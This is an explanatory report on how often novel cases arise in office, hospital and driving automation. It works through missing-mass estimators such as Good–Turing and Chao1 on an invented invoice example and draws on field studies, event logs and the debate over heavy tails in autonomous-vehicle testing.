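# How Often Real Workflows Hit Novel Cases That Break Automation

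## What counts as a novel case

Automation performs a task by applying rules, or patterns drawn from data, to one case after another. A case is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one invoice, one hospital stay or one taxi trip. Most cases resemble earlier ones, and the automation handles them without trouble. Others differ in a way its builders did not allow for, and anyone deciding whether to automate a job will want to know how common those are. Published figures that seem to answer this question often count something else, such as breakdowns or calls for human help, so the terms need to be defined first.

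When a company uses software to pay its suppliers, an ordinary case is an invoice that arrives with an order number. The software finds the order, checks that the goods and the amount match, and schedules the payment.

An invoice with no order number is an exception because the normal procedure does not cover it. But everyone in the accounts department has seen the problem before, and the company has a routine for it. Staff either search the supplier's open orders or send the invoice back. Software makers build for such exceptions. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists one AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps) for invoices with missing goods receipts, and others for gaps in references.

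A novel case is one of a kind absent from the experience, rules or data behind the automation. For example, a supplier goes bankrupt, and a court-appointed trustee sends a notice that all sums owed must go to a different account. Software that reads documents could well find the supplier's name and an amount in the notice and pay the old account.

*Considerations on Resource Usage in Exceptions and Failures in Workflows* (2009) makes much the same distinction for workflow software. It separates expected exceptions, which a designer can predict while modelling the process, from unexpected ones, which usually halt the process until a person steps in. For driverless cars, Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast from an object that nobody foresaw. Both can take the car outside its operating limits,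 but only the unforeseen object counts as a novel case.

### Novel compared with what

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) describes novelty as "an agent-specific concept". The bankruptcy notice is new to the payment software, but a clerk who has worked through two supplier bankruptcies would recognise it at once, and a language model trained on a lot of legal text may read it without difficulty.

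*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) defines novelty by how much a situation differs from past experience. Let E be the record of every situation the system has met, and let D(w, w′) measure how much two situations differ for the purposes of the task. A new situation w′ is novel if even its closest match in E differs from it by more than a threshold δ. Whoever applies the definition has to choose E, D and δ, and each choice can change how many cases count as novel.

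The reference set may be the rules programmers wrote, the examples in a training set, or the past cases someone examined before the project began, and the choice can change which cases count as novel. *Exceptions in Business Processes in Relation to Operational Performance* (Dijkman, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 2017) compares 4,014 logged cases of a product-change procedure at an electronics manufacturer with the company's own process model, a diagram of the permitted sequences of steps. The most common path, which 2,400 of the cases followed, did not appear in the diagram. Those cases would count as novel if the reference set were the diagram, but as routine if it were the log.

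*DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner example of counting against a stated reference set. The benchmark tests software that reads invoices and similar documents. The researchers grouped documents by layout, then sorted the test documents by how often each layout occurred in the training data. A quarter had a layout that never occurred there, a quarter had one that occurred one to three times, and half had one that occurred more often. The researchers chose these shares, so the 25% does not estimate how often a real accounts department meets a new layout.

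How much an unseen layout matters depends on the system that reads it. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, report that an earlier, purpose-trained classifier reached 91.86% precision on invoice templates from its training data and 67.20% on templates it had not met. They then gave two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small, three example invoices and tested them on other templates. The models' best scores were 97.61% and 96.11% on F1, which combines precision with completeness. The comparison is loose because the metrics and test templates differ, the invoices are synthetic, and both models are now old. It still shows why the number of new layouts may predict little about a newer system's errors, even if it predicted an older system's errors well.

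With the threshold, the difficulty is deciding how finely to divide cases into types. Liu and colleagues describe a system that has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens and then meets a tiger, which is new but fits the existing class. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives the example of a missile that flies 51 km when the system's model puts the maximum at 50. This is strictly a novelty, but it most likely makes no difference. Depending on how fine the types are, every invoice could count as new or none could, so a novelty rate means little until its author states the types.

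Rare cases are not always novel either. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive's salary, which is an outlier in the payroll data but is well known.

### Novelty, failure and requests for help

Whether a case is novel and whether the automation copes with it are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | The automation handles it | The automation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar case | It pays an ordinary invoice correctly | It misreads a digit on a layout it has processed hundreds of times |
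| Novel case | It reads a new layout correctly | It pays the old account of the bankrupt supplier |

Boult and colleagues gave a small demonstration of novel cases using a simulation in which a program keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. They changed the strength of gravity or the length of the pole without updating the program's internal model. Within reasonable limits, the program performed as well as before, a result they call managed novelty. Its performance dropped when they added a steady sideways force. People also handle situations they have never met before. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of motorists in Japan in 2011 who met a tsunami wave on the road and promptly turned round.

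Familiar cases that fail are easy to overlook because people tend to look for something strange in a case that failed, and often there is nothing strange to find. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that a content filter at the model's provider had crashed 26 of 58 failed runs of one AI agent system. Those crashes don't show whether the tasks were new.

The escalation rate, the share of cases handed to a human, differs from both the novelty rate and the failure rate. It depends on the detection rate, which is the share of novel cases that the automation flags, and on how often the automation flags familiar cases by mistake. Suppose that 1,000 invoices arrive in a month and 20 are novel. The software flags 80% of the novel invoices and 5% of the familiar ones, so a clerk receives 16 novel invoices and 49 familiar ones. The software processes the rest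 alone. Three of the four remaining novel invoices go wrong, as do 1% of the 931 remaining familiar ones, or about nine. The month then has a novelty rate of 2%, an escalation rate of 6.5% and a failure rate of about 1.2%, and novel invoices account for a quarter of the failures. If an engineer raised the detection rate to 100%, escalations would rise to 69 and failures would fall to about nine, but the novelty rate would still be 2%.

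High detection rates are hard to reach because the gap in a system's knowledge that makes a case novel can also keep the system from recognising it as novel. Koopman and Widen give the example of a vision system whose training data contains too few people in yellow clothing. It may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a construction worker, or even as a person, and its output may give no sign of a problem. Obvious errors are easier to catch. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately broken software tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The experiment tested tool faults, not novel cases, but a bankruptcy notice with a name and an amount in the usual places is more like a plausible wrong value than an explicit error message.

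Flagging more steps is not always better. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models a checker that reviews each step of an agent's work and attempts repairs. The checker improves the result only if it fixes more errors than it introduces by flagging and changing correct steps.

Severity has to be measured separately from all of these rates, because the expected loss can be large when novel cases are rare and trivial when they are common. The automotive safety standard that Koopman and Widen start from defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An order number that is missing every day may take a clerk a few minutes to deal with each time, while one large payment to a bankrupt supplier's old account may be unrecoverable.

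### Per mile, per case or per step

A rate also needs a unit of exposure. Vehicle operators count events per mile, offices count them per invoice or per patient, and researchers who study AI agents often count them per step. Converting between units requires knowledge of the work. For example, if taxi trips average five miles, an event that occurs once in 10,000 miles affects about one trip in 2,000.

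Exceptions that are rare at each step can still affect a large share of cases. If each step independently has a chance p of an exception, the chance of at least one exception in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, just under 10% of 10-step cases contain at least one exception, compared with about 39% of 50-step cases and about 63% of 100-step cases.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that exceptions are independent. In 100 cases of 50 steps each, a 1% exception rate per step produces 50 exceptions. These could affect anywhere from one case, if they all occur in the same one, to 50 cases, if each occurs in a different one. The per-step rate alone therefore only places the per-case rate between 1% and 50%. Real exceptions are likely to cluster, since a supplier that forgets the order number, for example, is more likely than most to get the address wrong too.

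The same question applies to errors, on which researchers have more data. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a less than even chance of completing 69 or more steps without an error. They treat this only as a baseline, since agents can recover from errors and one error can make another more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct reasoning step and 8.9% after an incorrect one.

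Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time might describe agents well, so that doubling a task's length squares the probability of success (70% becomes 49%). In 2026 Ord withdrew this view and proposed that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the usual data cannot establish the decline either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that models did the same opening steps less accurately when the whole task had twice as many steps. A per-step rate measured on short tasks may therefore not hold for long ones, even if the steps are identical.

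### The long tail and drift

In many kinds of work, there are too many possible novel cases for engineers to work through them all. These cases form a long tail, meaning a large number of case types that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the work. Dijkman and colleagues found a long tail in the records of five organisations, where 98.5% of the distinct paths that cases followed each accounted for less than 1% of cases. At Volvo, computer incidents followed more than 2,100 paths that were missing from the written model of the procedure for handling them. Each of these paths averaged about two cases, but together they accounted for more than half of the 7,554 cases.

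Novel cases can be common as a group even when each type is rare. Because each type is rare, even a large sample of past cases will miss types that are still to come. Statisticians can estimate the probability that the next case belongs to an unseen type, called the missing mass, from how often each known type has appeared.

Marron and colleagues give several reasons why designers can never list every case in advance. People invent new objects after a system goes into service, and customers install it in places its developers never visited. Familiar conditions occur in unfamiliar combinations, attackers look for whatever the developers neglected, and developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money.

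Some of these reasons involve drift, a change over time in the kinds of case that arrive or in the systems the automation depends on, including its written rules. Drift can make past experience a poor guide even when every case looks familiar. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an AI agent processes a $45,000 invoice under written instructions that require a purchasing review only from $50,000. The company had lowered the limit to $25,000 without updating the instructions, so an invoice with only familiar features now needed different treatment. The agent also ignored a database field that marked the supplier for review, because the instructions did not mention it.

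Drift also limits how far back a useful record can go. At the electronics manufacturer, Dijkman and colleagues had nearly two years of cases but discarded those that predated a change in the procedure, because the company had handled them differently. A longer record contains more rare types, but also more cases from a process that no longer exists.

### Which evidence measures which quantity

No common source of evidence captures frequency, detection and severity together.

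| Kind of evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical estimates from counts of case types | The chance that the next case is of an unseen type | Whether the automation would handle that case |
| Field studies and event logs (records of the steps in each case) | Exceptions and rare paths | Whether a rare path is new to a given system |
| Records of office software bots | The share of cases that finish without a human, and breakdowns | Whether novelty, drift or a plain fault caused the rest |
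| Disengagement reports from vehicle tests | How often autonomous driving ended, usually per mile | Whether the situation was new |
| Driverless taxi records | Requests for help, stranded vehicles and some severe outcomes | Novel situations that the vehicle handled alone |
| Error analyses of AI agent benchmarks | Failures and their apparent causes | How often such tasks arise in real work |
| Experiments that insert unexpected events | Detection and handling once a novel event occurs | How often such events occur naturally |
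| Usage logs and surveys of deployed agents | Human interventions and reported problems | Novel cases that nobody noticed |

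## Estimating how much of a task has not been seen yet

An organisation can estimate how often new types of case will turn up by looking at the types it has met only once or twice. If many types in a long record occur only once, there are probably many more to come, but if nearly every type occurs many times, few are likely to be missing.

All the formulas use the same invented example. An accounts department sorts its last 1,000 invoices into types, treating two invoices as the same type if staff should handle them the same way. It finds 150 types. Sixty of these occur once, 20 occur twice, 10 occur three times and five occur four times. The other 55 types each occur at least five times and account for the remaining 850 invoices. In the formulas, n is the number of cases (1,000), S is the number of types found (150), and f₁, f₂, f₃ and f₄ are the numbers of types that occur exactly once,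 twice, three times and four times.

### The chance that the next case is new

The standard estimate of the missing mass is f₁/n, the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of cases. In the example it is 60/1,000, or 6%, so coverage is 94%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked out the theory while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Turing never published the theory but allowed Good to do so, according to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*.

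This works because an invoice picked at random from the pile of 1,000 has a 6% chance of being one of the 60 whose type occurs only once, and so of having a type not found among the other 999. The next invoice to arrive is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with all 1,000, so its chance of being a new type should also be about 6%.

The algebra confirms this. A type that makes up a fraction p of all invoices is absent from a sample of n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all types. The expected value of f₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which differs only by a factor of (1 − p) in each term. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018) use the formula in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* to search for dangerous faults in a power grid with too many possible faults to simulate. They show that the estimate is too high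 on average, by at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points here.

Similar reasoning estimates the true share of the types already seen. The 60 singletons (types seen once) make up 6% of the pile, but their estimated true share is 2f₂/n, or 4%, where f₂ is the number of types seen twice. The estimate is lower because types seen only once in 1,000 invoices are often overrepresented, since other types just as rare didn't appear at all.

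### How many types are missing

Ecologists often use a formula called Chao1 to estimate the number of missing types, which the missing mass does not give. Chao1 estimates the total number of types as S + f₁²/(2f₂). In the example, this is 150 + 3,600/40, or 240 types, of which 90 are still unseen.

The formula follows from assuming that the rare types all arrive at random and at the same average rate, λ per 1,000 invoices. The number of types seen once should then be λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once. The department saw 60 types once and 20 twice, so λ/2 is 20/60 and λ is two-thirds. That puts the number of unseen types at 60 divided by two-thirds, or 90. Each of them would turn up about once in 1,500 invoices.

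Rare types are not all equally rare, and those still missing tend to be rarer than those seen once. The true total is therefore probably above 240, and statisticians treat Chao1 as a lower bound. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, tested it and many other methods on simulated populations of 10,000 species. Simple methods that rely on singletons often gave good lower bounds, but their estimates tended to be too low when some species were much more common than others and the sample held only 1% to 5% of the population. The Chao1 formula also cannot be used when no type occurs exactly twice, and one common substitute in that case is S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.

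Lladser, Gouet and Reeder (2011), in *Extrapolation of Urn Models via Poissonization*, recommend estimating the unseen share instead of the number of unseen types, because even a small share can contain a very large number of types. An unseen share of 6% could consist of 90 types that each make up one invoice in 1,500, or of 60,000 types that each make up one in a million. A clerk who handles whatever the software rejects would have the same amount of work either way, but an engineer writing a rule for every type could finish only in the first case.

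### New types in the next batch

A third formula, by Good and a co-author named Toulmin, predicts how many new types will appear in a further m cases. If t is m/n, the size of the new batch relative to the old one, the prediction is

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − f₄t⁴ + …

For another 1,000 invoices, t is 1, and the first four terms give 60 − 20 + 10 − 5, or about 45 new types. For another 500, t is 0.5, and the same terms give about 26.

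The signs alternate because a new type is one that is absent from the first batch and present in the second. For a type that averages λ appearances per batch, the probability of being new is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)). Expanded as a series, this equals the chance of seeing the type exactly once in a batch, minus the chance of seeing it exactly twice, plus the chance of seeing it exactly three times, and so on. Adding up each of these chances over all types gives the expected values of f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the department already has the actual counts.

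The missing mass of 6% implies that about 60 of the next 1,000 invoices will belong to types not yet seen. This is more than the predicted 45 new types because some of those types will arrive more than once. The software will receive about 45 novel invoices if staff teach it each new type the first time it appears, and about 60 if nobody updates it.

The formula is reliable only for batches up to the size of the original record. For 2,000 more invoices, the four terms give 120 − 80 + 80 − 80, or 40 new types, which is impossible because it is fewer than the prediction for 1,000. Schmitz and Rahmann explain that the estimate is nearly unbiased when t is at most 1, but that the series may not settle on a value when t is larger. Newer methods limit the effect of the later terms or replace the series with a more stable curve. In Schmitz and Rahmann's tests, two of these methods, PreSeq and RichnEst,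 gave accurate totals for samples up to 10 times the size of the original.

### How far off the estimate can be

Bubeck and colleagues give an error bound for the Good–Turing estimate that holds for any mix of types. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within about (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n) of the true missing mass. At 95% confidence and n = 1,000, the bound is 16 percentage points, so the department could conclude only that its missing mass is between zero and 22%. It would need about 255,000 invoices to reduce the bound to one point.

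The typical error is much smaller than the bound, which has to cover the worst possible mix of types. The proof of the bound assumes that replacing any one of the 1,000 invoices could change f₁ by as much as two. But 850 of the invoices belong to types that occur at least five times, and swapping one of these for another common invoice does not change f₁, so most of the error comes from rare types. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) shows that the spread of the missing mass around its average depends on the sum of p²(1 − p)ⁿ over all types, to which common types add almost nothing. The paper estimates this sum as about 2f₂/n², which gives a spread of about 0.6 of a percentage point for the invoices.

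The count f₁ also varies by chance. If the different types arrive independently, the variance of the total error is about (f₁ + 2f₂)/n². The standard error in the example is then √100/1,000, or one percentage point, and the 95% range is about 4% to 8%. This range is not guaranteed, but it reflects the likely error better than the range of zero to 22%.

The estimate is less precise with smaller samples. If the department had looked at only 100 invoices and found six singletons and two pairs, the estimate would still be 6%, but with a standard error of about three percentage points. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) studies how easily such estimates shift. One example uses 15 answers that a language model gave when asked which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers fell into six meanings, three of which occurred once, so the Good–Turing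 estimate was 3/15, or 20%, close to the assumed true value of 21%. If one of those three answers had repeated a common one instead, the estimate would have dropped to 13%.

Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50%, with a stronger pull when singletons make up more of the sample. They ran 360 experiments on artificial data, with samples as small as 25, and on word counts from Shakespeare and Google. The correction did better than the plain estimate on the word counts, but the two did about equally well at estimating missing mass on the artificial data. So there may not be much to gain from refining the formula when the sample is tiny, and a department with so few invoices sorted would do better to sort more.

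Another calculation applies when a team fixes its list of known types first and then checks fresh cases against it. If none of n fresh cases is novel, the 95% upper limit on the novelty rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no novel case among n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no novel case among 1,000 invoices therefore gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, which still allows about three novel invoices a month in a department that receives 1,000 a month.

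### Heavy tails

The shape of the long tail determines how quickly the missing mass falls as the record grows. Suppose the number of types found in n cases grows in proportion to nᵃ, where a lies between 0 and 1. The missing mass, which is the chance that the next case is a new type, equals the rate at which this count is rising, so it falls in proportion to nᵃ⁻¹. Cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many cases when a is 0.5 and 100,000 times as many when a is 0.8.

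This kind of growth occurs when the frequencies of the types follow a power law. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) defines this to mean that the frequency of the type ranked j is roughly proportional to 1/j^(1/a). If a is 0.5, the hundredth most common type is about 10,000 times rarer than the most common one. A tail that shrinks this slowly is called a heavy tail.

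The invoices could well have such a tail. Under a power law the missing mass is about aS/n, and setting this equal to its estimate, f₁/n, gives an a of about f₁/S, or 0.4. The other counts also fit reasonably well, since a power law with this exponent predicts about 18 types seen twice and 10 seen three times. But the counts are also consistent with the Chao1 estimate of 240 types, which treats the 90 unseen ones as equally common. The two models give very different forecasts.

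| Invoices examined | Types found, if 240 exist | Missing mass | Types found, if a = 0.4 | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 6% | 150 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 194 | 3.1% | 198 | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 240 | 0.015% | 377 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 240 | almost zero | 946 | 0.4% |

After another 1,000 invoices, the two forecasts differ by four types, which is well within the range of chance. After 10,000 invoices, the missing mass is a hundred times larger in one than in the other. A forecast that far ahead depends far more on the assumed shape of the tail than on the sampling error in f₁.

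Heavy tails do make the current missing mass easier to estimate. An error of one percentage point is harmless when the missing mass is 30% and serious when it is 0.5%, so statisticians often measure the error relative to the true value. Favaro and Naulet prove that no estimator can guarantee any relative accuracy for every mix of types. With a power law, however, the relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−a/2), according to Ayed and colleagues, because new singletons keep appearing when the tail is heavy. This improvement is slow, since halving the relative error takes 16 times as many cases when a is 0.5, but they also show that no other estimator can do better across all power laws. If the tail is very light, the relative error can fail to shrink at all, because even a long record holds only a handful of singletons and the estimate depends heavily on whether there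 happen to be two or none.

### The argument from driving

The best-known heavy-tail argument about automation concerns driverless cars. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a developer who tests it for a billion miles and fixes whatever goes wrong. How much the fixes help depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

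In Koopman's first example, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion-mile test turns up every kind about 10 times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. In the second example, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The total rate is still one surprise per million miles, but the test reveals only 1% of the kinds. After the developer fixes these, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, an improvement of 1%.

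The developer could use the Good–Turing estimate to find out which of these situations it was in. Both tests produce about 1,000 surprises. In the first example, hardly any kind of surprise would occur just once. In the second, about 990 kinds would, so the estimate would be that 99% of future surprises will be of kinds that did not occur in the test.

Koopman chose these numbers to illustrate the argument and did not measure them. The slide that shows the real world with a heavy tail has a question mark in its title. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a short note from the same year (2018), is also cautious, saying that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety merely by driving the cars and fixing each failure. The note recommends inferring whole classes of unusual situations from the ones observed, and building cars that can detect surprises and stay safe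 during them.

One commenter on *What's hard about long tails*, a LessWrong post, objects that large technology companies build very complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them as they appear. The post's author replies that such software is full of bugs, and that this is tolerated because the bugs rarely kill anyone. The commenter also argues that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below some threshold, and that fixing problems one at a time may be enough to reach it in some fields. This seems right, and it fits Koopman's arithmetic. In the second example, the developer has no problem if one surprise per million miles is acceptable, but a target of one per 100 million is hopeless.

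Koopman's later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, also says that the goal is to catch enough rare cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, rather than to catch them all. Koopman thinks reaching that goal is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. The essay adds that retraining a car on a known problem does not always fix it, a difficulty the 2018 example leaves out.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue instead that the difficulty arises because dangerous events are rare and driving involves a huge number of variables. As a result, most driving data contain almost no information about the events that matter, a problem they call the curse of rarity. They do not consider the shape of the tail essential.

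Their mathematical argument concerns how a neural network learns. At each step of training, the software averages over a batch of data to estimate how it should adjust the network. Suppose that only one example in a million is dangerous, and that the ordinary examples add noise but contribute nothing useful on average. Under some simplifying assumptions, the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be if the software kept only the contributions of the dangerous examples. The curse also gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

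Rarity also makes safety hard to prove. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives a rate for human drivers of about one fatal event per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an autonomous car would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal event to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse.

The curse of rarity can apply to a single, well-understood kind of event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and developers can reduce the problem by collecting or simulating more examples, whereas Koopman's argument concerns events that nobody knows to simulate. Liu and Feng also suggest models that generalise better, and note that people learn to drive in under 100 hours. If a system can reason through unfamiliar situations, a large missing mass need not mean a high failure rate, which would weaken Koopman's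 argument too.

### What the formulas take for granted

All of these formulas assume that cases are drawn independently from a fixed mix of types and that every case is sorted correctly. Real work departs from these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the estimates.

Cases often arrive in clusters, which can make the Good–Turing estimate too low. Suppose every new supplier sends its first five invoices together, all with the same unusual tax treatment. The new type then enters the record with a count of five and never appears as a singleton, so the department's estimate could be 0% even while new types arrived every week. Counting each supplier's batch as one case would solve this problem.

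Clusters matter for staffing too, even if the average is right. A clerk can cope with 60 novel invoices spread over a month but not with 60 in one morning. Koopman and Widen mention a group of driverless taxis that stopped together, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile network. The San Francisco blackout also put many vehicles in the same unfamiliar situation at once.

The mix of types may also change. An estimate based on f₁ from last year's record doesn't account for a tax reform in January. Koopman (2025) makes the same point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* about test mileage, which any software update or change in the operating environment may invalidate. The accounts department can check for drift by using its first 500 invoices to predict how many new types the next 500 will contain, and then counting them. If it finds far more than it predicted, the work is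 probably changing, and the estimate from the whole record is likely to be too low.

Labelling errors can greatly distort these estimates because the formulas depend heavily on singletons. A clerk who mistypes a code can create a type that does not exist. Suppose 20 of the 60 singletons, or 2% of all labels, were really common invoices with wrong labels. Correcting them would reduce f₁ to 40 and the number of types found to 130. The estimated missing mass would fall from 6% to 4%, the estimated number of unseen types from 90 to 40, and the forecast of new types in the next 1,000 invoices from 45 to 25.

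Biologists have the same trouble with DNA sequences. Schmitz and Rahmann note that singletons in such data are likely to be sequencing errors, and that researchers often delete them before analysis. Deleting them here would reduce the Good–Turing estimate to zero, so it is safer to have someone recheck each of the 60 invoices. The opposite mistake, where a clerk files a novel invoice under a familiar type, is harder to find because the invoice then looks like any other in the record.

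The definition of a type affects the result most. Sorting the invoices only by whether they had an order number would give a missing mass of zero, while treating every combination of supplier, amount and date as a type would make it nearly 100%. Analysts working from an event log are tempted to define types too finely, because each variant can serve as a ready-made type even when the order of two steps doesn't matter.

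Grouping cases by the handling they need, as the department did, avoids both extremes. But it takes judgement, because familiar features can combine in ways that need different handling. Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. A list of types based only on the objects in view would count both scenes as the same familiar case.

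## Field studies and event logs of office and hospital work

In field studies, researchers question or watch workers to find unusual cases. Other researchers analyse event logs, the records that office and hospital software keeps of the steps in each case. Field studies find that exceptions are common but rarely report how many were new. Event logs allow exact counts, but usually of new sequences of steps, which may not be new kinds of case.

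### Studies of people at work

In *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967), the sociologist Charles Perrow classed work by how many exceptional cases it brings, meaning cases that seem unfamiliar to the workers, and by whether workers have a known method for analysing them. Bulk steel mills have few exceptions and known methods for analysing them. Makers of heavy machinery have many, but their engineers can work them out. Specialty glass makers have few exceptions and aerospace firms have many, but both have to rely on experience and judgement to deal with them.

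Whether software can handle a novel case depends heavily on whether a method for it exists. An order for a machine that nobody has built before is novel, but design software may be able to handle it by applying the usual rules. A rare flaw in a batch of glass could be beyond any software if even the experts cannot say how they would diagnose it.

Later researchers turned Perrow's scheme into questionnaires. Withey, Daft and Cooper (1983) compared several of these in *Measures of Perrow's Work Unit Technology* and built a new one, with five questions about exceptions and five about how well people can analyse the work. In one question, respondents rate how repetitious their duties are. The answers can rank departments from more to less routine, but a score of five out of seven does not show what share of cases are exceptions. An experienced clerk may also call a job repetitious because its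 unusual cases have become familiar, even though they would be new to software.

*Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995) is one of the most detailed sources on how often exceptions occur, though it covers a single office. Strong and Miller studied how a large American electronics manufacturer handled about 100,000 customer orders a year. They interviewed managers and expert staff, watched the work for eight days and classified the 602 activities they saw. They also used company records on about 1,000 orders. The company employed 100 people to check and correct orders, even though its software was supposed to do most of the work, including choosing a factory for each component and a month for delivery.

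Strong and Miller define an exception as a case that the computer cannot process correctly without human help. They found eight major types, which affected from 1% to 100% of orders. One type affected every order because the software chose only the month of production and a person had to pick the week. Between 25% and 50% of orders had a component assigned to the wrong factory. The assignment rules were correct when installed, but the company had since opened some factories and merged others. About 10% of orders arrived with missing or wrong details about the components, and 2% with a problem in the address, credit or other administrative details.

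About 8% of orders, or 8,000 a year, left the office with an exception that nobody had caught. Factory staff found most of these later, and customers found the rest when a product came late or did not work.

These figures reveal little about novelty, partly because Strong and Miller counted an exception type as major only if it affected more than 15% of orders or took more than five minutes per order to handle. They also excluded one-off events such as fires and floods, since nobody can develop a routine for them. The study therefore covers the exceptions that staff knew well and omits many of the rare ones.

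The company's attempts to automate the corrections give a better idea of how much unusual work there was. It built two expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, to fix the factory assignments. The one for mid-sized products handled about 98% of orders correctly. The one for large products went into use at 80%, although the company's usual minimum was 95%. Staff handled the remaining 20% of large orders, which were complex and rare, some possibly unique. Strong and Miller think the developers had decided that rules for those orders would cost more than they saved. The 20% therefore reflects what was worth automating in the early 1990s, and it includes rare orders of kinds staff had seen before.

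### Exceptions that leave no record

Much of this work did not appear in the company's rules. The official policy was to process orders first come, first served, but staff gave some customers priority based on an unwritten list. Salespeople sent in incomplete orders to meet sales targets, and the factories often accepted them because they could start building a product before they knew where to ship it. Experts processed 1.5 times as many orders as novices, who spent more time asking colleagues for information that nobody had written down.

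Workers also adapt to software in ways that make its records misleading. Strong and Miller cite a 1986 study by Les Gasser in which engineers learned to enter false values to get correct results from a program. A log of that program would show an ordinary calculation. Lucy Suchman's *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983) describes two people in an accounting office who reconstruct the history of an overdue bill from incomplete papers. They try to produce an orderly file, and a later reader could easily assume that the case had followed the standard steps.

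Airline pilots deal with many problems that don't appear in accident statistics. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the American pilots' union ALPA, cites audits in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The audits suggest that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. The union also reports about 629,000 successful jet flights worldwide for every accident between 2007 and 2016. If the 20% rate held across all those flights, crews would have managed malfunctions on roughly 126,000 flights for each accident.

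The union has an interest in showing that pilots are indispensable, and the 20% figure does not distinguish a failed reading light from a failed engine. Many malfunctions also have a printed checklist, so they are exceptions but not novel cases. Still, the figures show that bad outcomes can be far rarer than exceptions when skilled people handle the exceptions. An organisation that removed those people would need another way to handle the same exceptions.

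### Counting sequences of steps

Analysts often reduce each case in an event log to its sequence of activities and call each distinct sequence a variant. Two patients belong to the same variant only if the hospital recorded the same activities for both, in the same order and with the same number of repeats.

In *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining*, Rafiei and van der Aalst (2020) give the counts for two very different public logs. One covers hospital patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and has 845 variants in 1,050 cases. The other covers loan applications at a Dutch bank and has 102 variants in 31,509 cases when restricted to changes in application status.

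These totals put limits on the missing mass, using the Good–Turing estimate from the previous section. The sepsis log has 1,050 cases and 845 variants. Each variant accounts for at least one case, which leaves 205 cases. Each variant that occurs more than once uses at least one of those 205, so at most 205 variants repeat and at least 640 occur exactly once. The estimated missing mass is therefore at least 640/1,050, or 61%. It could be as high as 80% if a single variant accounted for all the repeats.

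In the loan log, at most 101 of the 102 variants can occur only once, so the estimate is at most 0.3%.

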